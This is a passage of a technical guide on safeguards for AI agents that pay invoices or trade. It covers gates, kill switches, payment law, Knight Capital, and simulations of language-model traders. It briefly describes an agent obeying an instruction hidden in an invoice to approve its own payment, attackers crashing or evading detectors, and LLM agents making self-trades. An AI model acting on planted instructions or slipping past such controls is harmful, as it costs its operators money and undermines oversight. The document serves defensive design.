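A check that runs alongside payments suits analysis that is too slow to hold up every payment. If the analysis takes a minute and the agent pays a $400 invoice every 20 seconds, the agent will make about three more payments, worth $1,200, before it is frozen. Whether the company can recover the first payment depends on the payment system. Banks used to bundle transfers and submit them at set times, which left a gap in which a customer might withdraw one. Instant transfers are sent individually at any hour, so they leave no such gap. Many card purchases still have one, because the seller first obtains an authorisation and takes the money later. Srivastava and Paul expect this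 gap to let an agent's wallet refuse a purchase based on a score. In the single-step payments they studied, a score that arrives after the payment can only be recorded.

A check that runs after a payment can use evidence that doesn't exist when the agent pays, such as the bank statement. For the agent that adds 10% tax to invoices that already include it, a nightly comparison with purchase orders would reveal the error after one day, when the company had overpaid about $8,000 on 200 invoices. Honest suppliers would probably credit the difference, but a fraudster wouldn't.

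The company can use all three placements by running fixed rules and a fast model inline, a language model judge alongside, and a reconciliation at night. It can also test an inline check before letting it intervene. Srivastava and Paul's open-source guard has an "observe" mode that scores each action without interfering, and an "enforce" mode that acts on the score.

### Adding up the delay

An inline check has five steps, and the payment waits for all of them. The table gives the time in milliseconds for three versions of the check.

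| Step | Fast model | Language model judge | Fast model that waits for late events |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Record the event | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Look up totals and supplier history | 5 | 5 | 6,000 |
| Score the payment | 20 | 700 | 20 |
| Apply the policy | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Return the answer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | about 45 | about 725 | about 6,040 |

The time to record the event is Kafka's usual time at its strictest acknowledgement setting. The judge's 700 milliseconds is typical of the older models that Advani tested. The six seconds is the wait for the watermark in the bank-account pattern. The lookup, fast-model and reply times are assumptions.

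The policy step, which compares the score and the amount with fixed rules, takes almost no time. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) reports timings that Amazon Web Services published for Cedar, its language for access rules. In tests, evaluating an access request took an average of 7 microseconds in ordinary code and 5 in a formally verified model. A payment policy that had to fetch an account balance first would take longer.

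Nearly all the delay therefore comes from waiting for data or running a large model. An operator that needs a faster answer can skip waiting for late events and run the judge alongside the payment.

### How long each payment system allows

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) sets a ten-second limit for instant transfers in euros. Within that time, the payee's bank must make the money available and confirm this to the payer's bank. If the payer's bank receives no confirmation in time, it must immediately restore the payer's account.

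The ten seconds start when the payer's bank receives the order. A check in the company's own proxy happens before that, so a company can hold an invoice for an hour without breaking any rule. The bank has much less time, since a six-second check there would leave four seconds for sending the payment and for any checks at the other bank.

The ten seconds allowed for an instant transfer are too short for a person to review it. Banks used to check both parties to each transfer against sanctions lists, and most of the transfers they flagged turned out to be innocent. They had no time to investigate flagged instant transfers, so they rejected them. The regulation moved the check outside the transfer. Banks now screen their own customers against EU asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and must not repeat that screening during an instant transfer.

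The accounts-payable company can move its checks in the same way. If a clerk has to confirm a supplier's new bank account when it changes, the later payment needs only a quick lookup. In the packaging case, the clerk would have had two days to do this. Scheduling payments also helps, because the ten seconds start at the later execution time that the customer and bank agree on.

In practice, a card issuer has a few seconds at most to approve or decline a payment. The 45-millisecond check fits easily within that time, and the judge might too. If the issuer doesn't answer in time, the card network can decide for it under rules agreed beforehand, which is called stand-in processing.

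A blockchain transfer can't be recalled after the network has confirmed it. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a given address, but a victim can't count on them to act within minutes. An inline check is therefore most valuable on a blockchain. The check can usually be slow unless the agent is trading, because the blockchain sets no deadline for the wallet's owner to sign a transfer.

### From a score to a response

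A gate has more options than paying or refusing. The table applies seven to the accounts-payable agent.

| Response | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The bank pays the invoice | Low score, within all limits |
| Ask for confirmation | The budget holder approves on a phone | The owner knows the answer |
| Hold | The payment waits until a clerk has called the supplier | Someone has to investigate |
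| Cap | Payments to new accounts may not exceed $500 | The risk depends on the amount |
| Slow down | One payment every five minutes | The speed is suspicious, but no single payment is |
| Block | The proxy refuses the payment | It breaks a fixed rule |
| Suspend the agent | The proxy refuses everything from this agent | The agent itself seems faulty or compromised |

Slowing the agent down is useful when the evidence is weak. At one $400 payment every five minutes, it spends $80 a minute instead of $1,200, so a clerk has time to look while the agent keeps working.

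Confirmation protects the company only if the agent can't supply it. An agent with access to the budget holder's email could click the approval link itself, perhaps following an instruction hidden in an invoice. The confirmation request should go to a device or account that the agent can't reach.

If the proxy responds to a held payment with a plain error message, the agent may retry the payment or split it. The proxy should instead reply that the payment is pending and include a reference, and it should keep the original idempotency key for any retry.

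Different responses need different thresholds. Srivastava and Paul set a review budget and a stricter threshold for blocking, which stopped 0.9% of legitimate test sessions. At that rate, the accounts-payable agent would have nearly two invoices wrongly blocked a day if each invoice were one session. The right thresholds depend on what a false alarm costs. Holding every suspicious payment for a person makes no sense when the payments are very small. At an assumed $1 per review, checking the benchmark's median payment costs 143 times the payment itself. Srivastava and Paul conclude that a person should instead examine the agent once enough evidence has built up.

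### When the check is unavailable

Sometimes the check gives no answer because the detector has crashed, the network is down or the time limit has passed. A gate that fails open then lets the payment through, while one that fails closed stops it.

If the detector is down for an hour while the agent is working, the agent would make 180 payments in that time, worth about $72,000. If the gate fails open, all of them go out without a score, and at the usual base rate of 0.5% about one is bad. If it fails closed, the suppliers wait an hour, which they would hardly notice. The accounts-payable company's gate should therefore fail closed, particularly because the estimate of one bad payment assumes an accidental outage, and an attacker who crashes the detector with a malicious attachment will have fraudulent invoices ready. A trading agent is a harder case, since it may need to sell a falling investment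 during the outage.

A gate that relies on an agent's history can't refuse every agent without one, because every new agent starts with none. It has to distinguish new agents from agents whose history it can't load. A short list of agents and their start dates, stored outside the stream processor, is enough to do this. If an agent has worked for six months and its record is empty, something has broken, and the gate should hold its payments.

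A new agent can start under tight fixed limits, such as paying only suppliers that clerks have paid before, and no more than $500 per payment or $5,000 per day. Under these limits, the company can lose at most $25,000 in the first week of five working days, however badly the detector performs. It can raise the limits as the agent's baseline becomes reliable.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Its developer, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, a Twitter account and access to trading services. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and sent the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token to give to people who begged for money online.

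In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer, pashpashpash, reports that the agent's session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded the 200-character limit, and the damaged conversation would not load again. In a new session, the agent read its old logs and resumed its habits but had lost track of the tokens it already owned. A user then asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and checked its balance only after the purchase. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them.

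Others suspected a numerical error. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000. One user suggested that it had misread another program's reply, taking millions for thousands. The amounts fit this theory too, since 52,439 tokens would have been worth about $250. The developer's version is better supported because it rests on the agent's own records and explains the crash. In both versions, the agent sent its whole balance when it meant to send a small gift.

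Reports also differ on what the tokens were worth. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* puts them at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $442,000 at a later peak, after the story had spread, but SolanaFloor gives $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes but got only around $40,000 because there were too few buyers. The agent probably could not have sold the tokens for much more, so $40,000 is a better estimate of the loss than the headline figures.

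A hard limit would have stopped the transfer whatever the cause. The agent's gifts were worth a few hundred dollars, so the wallet could have rejected anything above $1,000. The limit would have had to cover every asset, including tokens that arrived after the developer set up the wallet, because a cap on SOL alone would have let this transfer through. For a token without a reliable price, the limit could be a share of the holding. A 1% limit would have let the agent send about 524,000 tokens, worth some $2,500.

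An inline detector would very likely have caught the transfer as well, since it was about 800 times the size of a normal gift. But the detector would have needed its own record of past gifts, stored where the agent's crash couldn't erase it. Checking the payee would not have helped, because the agent sent the tokens to the person it intended.

An alert after settlement would have come too late, because no one could reverse the transfer and the recipient had sold the tokens within 15 minutes. A freeze at that point could only have protected what remained in the wallet.

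Pash had advised other developers not to give agents guardrails or tell them what not to do, because restrictions make them seem soulless. That advice concerns an agent's personality, which a limit inside the wallet doesn't change. The agent needn't be told about the limit before it tries to exceed it.

### Proving that an action obeys the rules

Rashie's *Type-Checked Compliance*, published in April 2026, makes the case for deterministic checks, which always give the same answer to the same input. Even a filter that blocks 99.9% of forbidden trades, Rashie argues, can't guarantee that a firm complies with the law. The paper proposes a gate called the Lean-Agent Protocol, based on Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. It works as follows:

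1. Compliance staff write a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital.
2. Aristotle, an AI system for mathematics made by the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean code, and Lean checks that the code is consistent.
3. When an agent tries to trade, a program intercepts the request and adds current facts, such as the available capital.
4. The program turns the request into a statement that the trade satisfies every rule.
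5. If Lean can verify a proof of the statement, the trade goes ahead. Otherwise the gate blocks it and records which rule failed.

With $80,000 available, a trade of $8,000 would pass and one of $8,001 would fail. Because the slow translation happens in advance, Rashie expects each check to take about 5 microseconds, compared with 500 milliseconds or more for a guard that calls a language model. But the 5-microsecond figure comes from tests of Cedar, and Rashie reports no tests of the protocol itself.

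The translation is the weakest step, as Rashie acknowledges. Lean can prove that a trade satisfies the code, but not that the code matches what the compliance staff meant. Suppose they wanted to limit the day's total to 10%, but Aristotle's translation limited each trade to 10% of the capital still available. Ten trades could spend 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the money, each with a valid proof. An attacker might also cause such an error by influencing the text the translator reads. Rashie's remedies include a fixed table that links each financial term to one symbol, and a trial period in which people compare the system's verdicts with their own.

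For a simple limit, one line of ordinary code gives the same answer as a proof. Formal methods are more useful when many rules interact. Amazon Web Services used Lean to prove that in Cedar, a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it, whatever their order. A company with hundreds of overlapping mandates could benefit from a similar guarantee.

The main objection to fixed rules is that they can't account for context. The $850 packaging payment is under the $2,000 limit and goes to an approved supplier, so a proof that it complies with the mandate would be correct but wouldn't help. Staff can turn some context into rules, for example by requiring a clerk's approval for every new account, but only for dangers they have foreseen. Strict rules also stop legitimate payments. Rashie's claim that the protocol would leave firms "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations"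 is therefore too strong.

### What payment law requires

European law already requires banks to offer two controls that suit agents. Under the 2024 regulation, a customer can set a maximum for instant transfers, per payment or per day, and the bank must refuse any order that exceeds it. The bank enforces this limit outside the agent. But the customer must be able to change it at any time before placing an order, so a company using an agent has to make sure that the agent's login can't raise it.

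The second control is a check of the payee's name. Before the payer authorises a transfer, the bank compares the name with the account number and warns the payer if they don't match. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this since October 2025. The check is a detector, because the law requires banks to let the payer authorise the transfer despite a mismatch. An agent might ignore the warning, and a bank that performed the check correctly isn't liable for the misdirected money. The company can turn the warning into a gate by having its proxy hold every payment with a mismatch. Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, but the company should be cautious about doing so.

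A new Payment Services Regulation will go further. According to The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), it will oblige the banks of both payer and payee to monitor transactions in real time, using data about the session and device as well as the payment. TechSpot's *EU strikes deal on new payment rules* reports that banks will have to block suspicious transactions, and that banks without appropriate fraud measures will have to reimburse customers. The European Parliament's final vote is provisionally due on 14 December 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that most of the rules would then apply from late 2028 or early 2029.

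The new refund right for deceived customers would not cover a forged supplier invoice. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes it as a right for consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their payment provider. The accounts-payable company isn't a consumer, and the fraudster posed as a packaging supplier.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

US law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised payments, typically to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, as Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains. This protection depends on whether the payment was authorised, which is hard to settle when an agent the customer appointed does something the customer didn't want.

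In late 2026, several large US banks answered that question in their own favour. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced that, from 24 November, the bank may treat requests from a customer's outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. According to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), under the new terms customers use agents at their own risk, and the banks disclaim any duty to monitor them. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had appointed, "including those you did not want or intend".

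JPMorgan Chase forbids outside agents from logging in with a customer's credentials. If a customer lets one in anyway, the bank treats everything the agent does as authorised. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* dates these terms to 27 October, while the National Law Review gives 1 January 2027. Citi also bars agents from logging in. Its customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. PNC and Citizens have adopted similar terms. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money, which happens 10 to 20 times a week.

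The banks have a reasonable security argument. An agent that uses the customer's password has all of the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record, so the bank can't tell whether the customer or the agent acted. The banks also have a commercial motive, because agents could move savings to accounts that pay more interest, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year. Citi's new terms don't apply to its own AI tools.

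These terms may not hold up in every dispute. Realtid's *Bankerna* notes that the disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows, and the National Law Review reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions but think the law may need clarifying. Until courts or regulators decide, a company that lets an agent use its bank account should assume that it will bear the loss and that the bank will not watch for the agent's mistakes.

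Wells Fargo also requires customers to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and produce it on request. Customers remain responsible until the bank has received notice. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that the agent received an order to stop but the agent carries on. The accounts-payable company can avoid that situation if only its proxy holds the bank credential. The company can then cut off the agent without the agent's cooperation, record the time of the cutoff as an event and send the bank a copy.

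## Limits, surveillance and kill switches for trading agents

A payment to a supplier can wait an hour while someone investigates an alert, but a trading agent's investments keep changing in value, so stopping the agent can be as costly as letting it continue. Firms that trade by computer have faced this problem for decades, and US and EU regulators require them to put several layers of control around their software. Language model agents need the same layers, but few have all of them.

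### From the order to the kill switch

Suppose the accounts-payable company gives a second agent $80,000 of spare cash to invest. The agent sends its orders through a proxy to a broker, which passes them to an exchange.

Before an order leaves, the proxy checks it against hard limits. It can reject an order that is too large, too far from the market price or a duplicate of an earlier one. A limit on the agent's total investment also has to count orders that the exchange hasn't filled yet. Suppose the company caps that total at $40,000 and the agent sends ten $8,000 orders within a second. If the proxy counts only completed trades, it may let all ten through. Counting each order as it leaves stops the agent after five.

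A message throttle restricts how often the agent can place, change or cancel orders. It catches an agent that sends the same small order thousands of times, even though each order is within the size limit. Cancellations need separate treatment, because a throttle that blocked them would leave unwanted orders in the market.

Real-time surveillance examines the stream of orders and trades for signs that something is wrong, such as an agent that keeps buying a share after reaching its target. Surveillance only detects problems, so a person or a gate has to act on its alerts.

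A kill switch cancels the agent's waiting orders and prevents new ones. It should act on the proxy or the broker's connection, because a model in the middle of a decision may not react in time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, takes over four minutes to reach a decision. None of the 15 academic designs the paper reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. The paper also cites a survey in which 72% of US banks had no kill switch for AI models or no procedure for reporting failures.

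### What US and EU rules require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010, and it is still in the federal regulations. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the broker to keep its financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control, so it can't leave them to a customer's agent. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

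*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, is the EU's equivalent for investment firms that use trading algorithms, and it is more specific about alerts and kill switches.

| Layer | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order leaves | Total credit or capital for each customer and the broker; price and size; duplicates | Price ranges; maximum order value and volume; market and credit risk limits |
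| Throttles | No separate message limit, but price and size checks can cover several orders in a short period | Maximum number of messages; automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions |
| Real-time surveillance | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Alerts within five seconds of the event |
| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders |

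The five-second deadline covers signs of disorderly trading. Alerts about possible market manipulation may wait until the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The bank-account pattern described earlier takes about six seconds to raise its alert because it waits for late events, so a similar pattern for orders would miss the five-second deadline unless the firm scored each event as it arrived.

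RTS 6 also requires a firm to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for every order. Without that information, a kill switch couldn't stop one faulty agent without stopping all the others. The required kill switch cancels only unfilled orders, so the firm still holds any positions the agent has already taken. The firm therefore needs a separate plan for managing those positions, and must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading.

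These rules offer a customer limited protection from its own agent. The US thresholds are meant to limit the broker's financial exposure. If the company's agent lost all $80,000 on fully paid shares, it might never cross one of them, so the company has to set its own loss limit.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in February 2026, gives non-binding guidance on how to apply RTS 6. Under this guidance, trading still counts as algorithmic if a person approves each order, because the software has chosen the order's terms. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. Firms should also consider retesting after changing a kill switch's logic or retraining a machine-learning component. A new version of a rented language model is probably also a reason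 to consider retesting, even if the firm has changed nothing itself.

ESMA reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, two years after a Citigroup trading error set off a flash crash in Nordic markets. It found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices varied and were "not always robust".

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a fault in Knight Capital's order router on 1 August 2012 led to a loss of over $460 million. Knight, which handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012, settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

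The router took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. The code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and determined when Power Peg should stop, and it hadn't retested Power Peg afterwards.

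A technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

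When trading began, the eighth server received 212 customer orders with the reused flag. Power Peg sent orders to the exchanges for each one. Because it had no working count, it kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but didn't tell the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second.

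Staff tried to find the fault while the router remained connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion.

The most important missing control was a hard limit between the router and the market. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router. The SEC notes that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had a price check, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. An agent's operator can make the same mistake by checking only the agent's instructions before other software turns them into orders.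 The final check has to come after every program that can create or change an order.

Knight's unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so enforcing that limit automatically would have stopped the router almost at once.

Surveillance was weak, but faster alerts alone probably wouldn't have helped much after the market opened. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, produced inaccurate reports when trading was heavy and couldn't block an order. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The 97 emails gave Knight a better chance to act, because it still had almost an hour and a half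 before the opening to disconnect the eighth server.

Knight also lacked instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Assuming losses grew at a steady rate, cutting off the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million instead of $460 million. Although Rule 15c3-5 doesn't mention a kill switch, the SEC concluded that Knight needed such instructions to meet its general duty to manage risk. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

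Knight had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send erroneous orders.

### Language models in a simulated order book

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (*TradeGauntlet*, 2026) tested how limits affect language models given legitimate trading tasks. They ran 1,680 simulated sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each 12-minute session, the model made a decision every minute. Its task was either to buy a set quantity as cheaply as possible or to act as a market maker, continually offering to buy and sell. Some sessions had no gate, and some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

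The buying task produced no conduct alerts. All the alerts in the market-making task were for self-trades, in which a new order from the agent matches one of its own waiting orders. Self-trades can make a market look busier than it is, although neither task included instructions to mislead anyone. Without a gate or reminder, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Haiku did so in 3 of its 240 ungated market-making sessions, a total that includes sessions with and without the reminder.

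The gates reject any order that would cause a self-trade, so the alerts disappeared. But the gate with the most checks also cut Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the quantities bought and sold, and measure how much market making the agent completed. Only 16 of that gate's 89 rejections were for self-trades, while 63 came from a limit on how many different prices the agent could quote. A gate that blocked only self-trades would therefore probably have removed the same alerts with a smaller loss of two-sided fills.

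The reminder cut the share of Sonnet's sessions with an alert by 11 percentage points, with no detectable loss of trading. With the reminder, Haiku completed less trading and its conduct didn't detectably improve. An operator can't assume that an instruction tested on one model will have the same effect on another.

### Why a detector behind a gate falls silent

Once a gate rejects every self-trade, a detector that examines completed trades can't find any. The same happens with limits on quantity. One of the gates in TradeGauntlet caps the total quantity Q of an agent's waiting orders on one side of the market, and one of the detectors raises an alert if that total becomes too large. Both compare Q with d, the quantity normally available at the best prices:

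Gate: reject any order that would make Q > 2d

Detector: raise an alert only if Q ≥ 3d

Between one accepted order and the next, Q can only fall, as the market fills orders or the agent cancels them. Nandi and colleagues prove that Q can never reach 3d under these rules. This holds even if d changes, because the detector uses the largest d recorded for the orders in question. The detector would therefore never raise an alert, whatever the agent was trying to do.

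Zero alerts therefore don't show that an agent complies with the rules. In the sessions with a gate, Sonnet still attempted 16 orders that would have traded against its own orders. To learn whether an agent has improved, the operator should run the detector on the orders the agent attempts, before the gate removes any, and count the orders the gate refuses. The detector behind the gate is still worth keeping, since an alert there would mean the gate had failed.

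A lack of alerts can also mean that the detector missed misconduct. Nandi and colleagues showed that a determined adversary could evade their conduct rules. They then trained a statistical detector that caught every manipulative session in their test, but its training data included the same kind of manipulation, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise other kinds.

The trained detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large, legitimate market maker, which replaces its quotes often, but none of the 400 sessions of four other legitimate traders. The false-positive rate was 3% over all 500 sessions and 15% for the market maker. An operator that looked only at the overall rate would miss that all the false positives fell on the market maker.

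### Few options agents have a limit on losses

Limits on order size protect an account poorly when an agent trades options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares, usually 100, at a fixed price until a certain date. The seller receives a fee and has to deliver the shares if the buyer exercises that right. Suppose an agent that owns no shares sells a call for $200 with a fixed price of $100 per share. If the market price rises to $180 and the buyer exercises the call, the agent has to buy 100 shares for $18,000 and deliver them for $10,000, so it loses $7,800 after the fee. The possible loss has no upper limit, but a gate that checks only the $200 fee would treat the order as small.

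In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) audited 26 options-trading systems, including eight interfaces that brokers provide for agents. They examined whether each system enforces its safeguards outside the model.

| Finding | Systems |
|---|---:|
| Enforces a limit outside the model before an order leaves | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Calculates and enforces a maximum loss before an order leaves | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |
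| Can trade without any required human step | 17 of 26 |
| Checks who wrote the text it reads, or compares market data from different sources | 0 of 26 |

The audit relied on public code and documentation, so a broker may have controls that it doesn't describe publicly. Some of the open-source projects also have few users. The figures are therefore a better guide to what a customer can verify than to how much customers' money is at risk.

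A required step before an order isn't necessarily an independent check. The broker tastytrade makes an agent do a trial run before placing an order, but the same agent performs both steps within 60 seconds. The trial run confirms that the two requests match, but it doesn't test whether the order is sensible. Alpaca's interface for agents has no confirmation step, but its brokerage refuses any option sale that would leave the customer without cover. Alpaca's fixed rule protects the account from uncovered option sales better than tastytrade's extra step does.

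### Hard limits and a fast path with 400 agents

A loss limit that is safe for one agent can cause trouble when hundreds of agents reach theirs together. Wang and Saxena studied this by simulating one hour of trading in a single stock. Each of 400 agents managed 300 shares and made a trading decision every four minutes, buying and selling with probabilities measured from three language models.

Two of the controls worked without calling a model:

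- Hard limits capped each agent's position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost more than 3%.
- A fast path froze all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall in price. The trigger was a fall within one minute of more than three standard deviations of ordinary one-minute price changes.

The table shows the average of the deepest price falls, in per cent, when the agents traded like DeepSeek's model.

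| | False news report | Large sale by another trader | Crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Hard limits only | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Fast path only | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Both | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

With both controls, the agents no longer caused or deepened a crash. The hard limits were less effective after the news report because agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of those runs still ended in a crash. The fast path responded to the price, so it worked whatever had prompted the selling.

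Many investors use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price, which triggered more stop-losses. In their simulation the stop-loss orders also bypassed the fast path, so the freeze couldn't prevent this. When many agents own the same share, a loss limit should therefore stop an agent from trading instead of making it sell.

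The fast path also raises false alarms. In a calm hour, 400 agents using the DeepSeek policy triggered it 0.6 times on average. Agents based on Google's Gemini model triggered it 2.4 times, which would freeze them for about 24 minutes. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. With that threshold and the hard limits, price falls stayed within 1.5 percentage points of those without agents.

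An exchange's own pause is a poor substitute. US exchanges pause trading in a large company's stock if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. In the simulation, none of the 300 runs with the false news report triggered a pause, because the range follows the average price of the previous five minutes and the agents sold gradually enough for that average to fall with the price.

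### When many agents stop at once

Stopping is safest when an agent holds nothing that can lose value quickly and nobody else depends on its orders, as with the accounts-payable agent. An agent that owns fully paid shares is nearly as safe to stop, because a halt leaves its owner no worse off than any other investor who holds on. Wang and Saxena tested this with true bad news that lowered the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, the agents' selling pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. With both controls, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value, so agents that stopped did better than those that sold near the bottom.

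A halt is more dangerous in the middle of a two-part trade. Suppose the company's agent buys $20,000 of shares and plans to short $20,000 of an index fund to limit its loss if the whole market falls. If the kill switch acts between the two orders, a 5% fall in the market could cost the company about $1,000. Borrowed money and options close to expiry create similar risks, because the position can get worse while the agent can't respond. Like a gate that fails closed during an outage, the halt might block a sale that would reduce the risk.

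The kill switch should therefore have an intermediate setting that rejects new investments but still accepts cancellations and orders that reduce a position. The proxy has to check each order against the broker's record of the agent's holdings, because a faulty agent could keep trading if the proxy relied on the agent's description of the order. A person handling the company's positions should be able to use this setting, but an agent that has reached its loss limit should remain halted, since automatic sales caused the collapses in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

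Simultaneous halts affect other traders too. If every halted agent was about to sell, the halt reduces downward pressure on the price. If the halted agents are market makers or likely buyers, it leaves the remaining sellers with fewer buyers. In the US flash crash of May 2010, many automated traders paused as prices fell sharply, which made it harder for others to sell. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused all trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. That pause stopped sellers as well as buyers, whereas a firm's kill switch stops only that firm's orders.

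Wang and Saxena's simulation provides little evidence about halts that remove buyers, because their controls stopped only the language model agents. Other traders kept buying whenever the price fell below the share's value. In a separate test with no agents in the market, halving those traders' demand doubled the fall in the outside crash from 9.2% to 18.4%. A halt that stopped half the buyers could therefore do as much damage as the 400 uncontrolled agents.

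Tight limits can drive out market makers even without a halt. When Nandi and colleagues capped waiting orders at twice the normal quantity, the larger of two legitimate market makers kept about the same trading volume. Lowering the cap to the normal quantity shut both out of the market almost entirely. If many brokers adopted the tighter cap, ordinary investors would find fewer orders to trade against.

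Firms can reduce these risks by setting different thresholds for different kinds of agent. A market maker might first offer smaller quantities at less favourable prices and withdraw only if its losses continue, while an agent that only buys and sells for its owner can stop at once. Restarts also carry risk, because hundreds of agents that resume after the same ten-minute pause and read the same prices may all place the same order. RTS 6 requires a designated member of staff to re-enable a system that has shut down after too many repeated executions. That person can check the agent's holdings and outstanding orders before letting it resume with lower limits.

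## The cost of false alarms when a detector can block

A false alarm from a detector that only raises alerts wastes a clerk's time. If a gate acts on the detector's score, a false alarm also stops a legitimate payment. The operator then has to weigh the harm from wrongful blocks against the losses the gate prevents, and the balance depends heavily on how rare bad payments are.

### Why most alerts are false

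A payment platform handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 0.1% are bad. Its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad payments | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate payments | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 / 10,890, or 8.3%, so 11 of every 12 alerts are false. For a base rate b, a recall r and a false-positive rate f, the general formula is:

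precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave 999 false alarms and raise precision to 47%. When bad payments are rare, precision depends mostly on how often the detector flags legitimate ones.

Precision depends on the base rate, so an attack that doubled bad payments to 2,000 a day would raise precision to about 15%. An operator that measures precision during a wave of fraud will therefore overestimate the detector's precision in a quiet month.

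### When blocking is worth it

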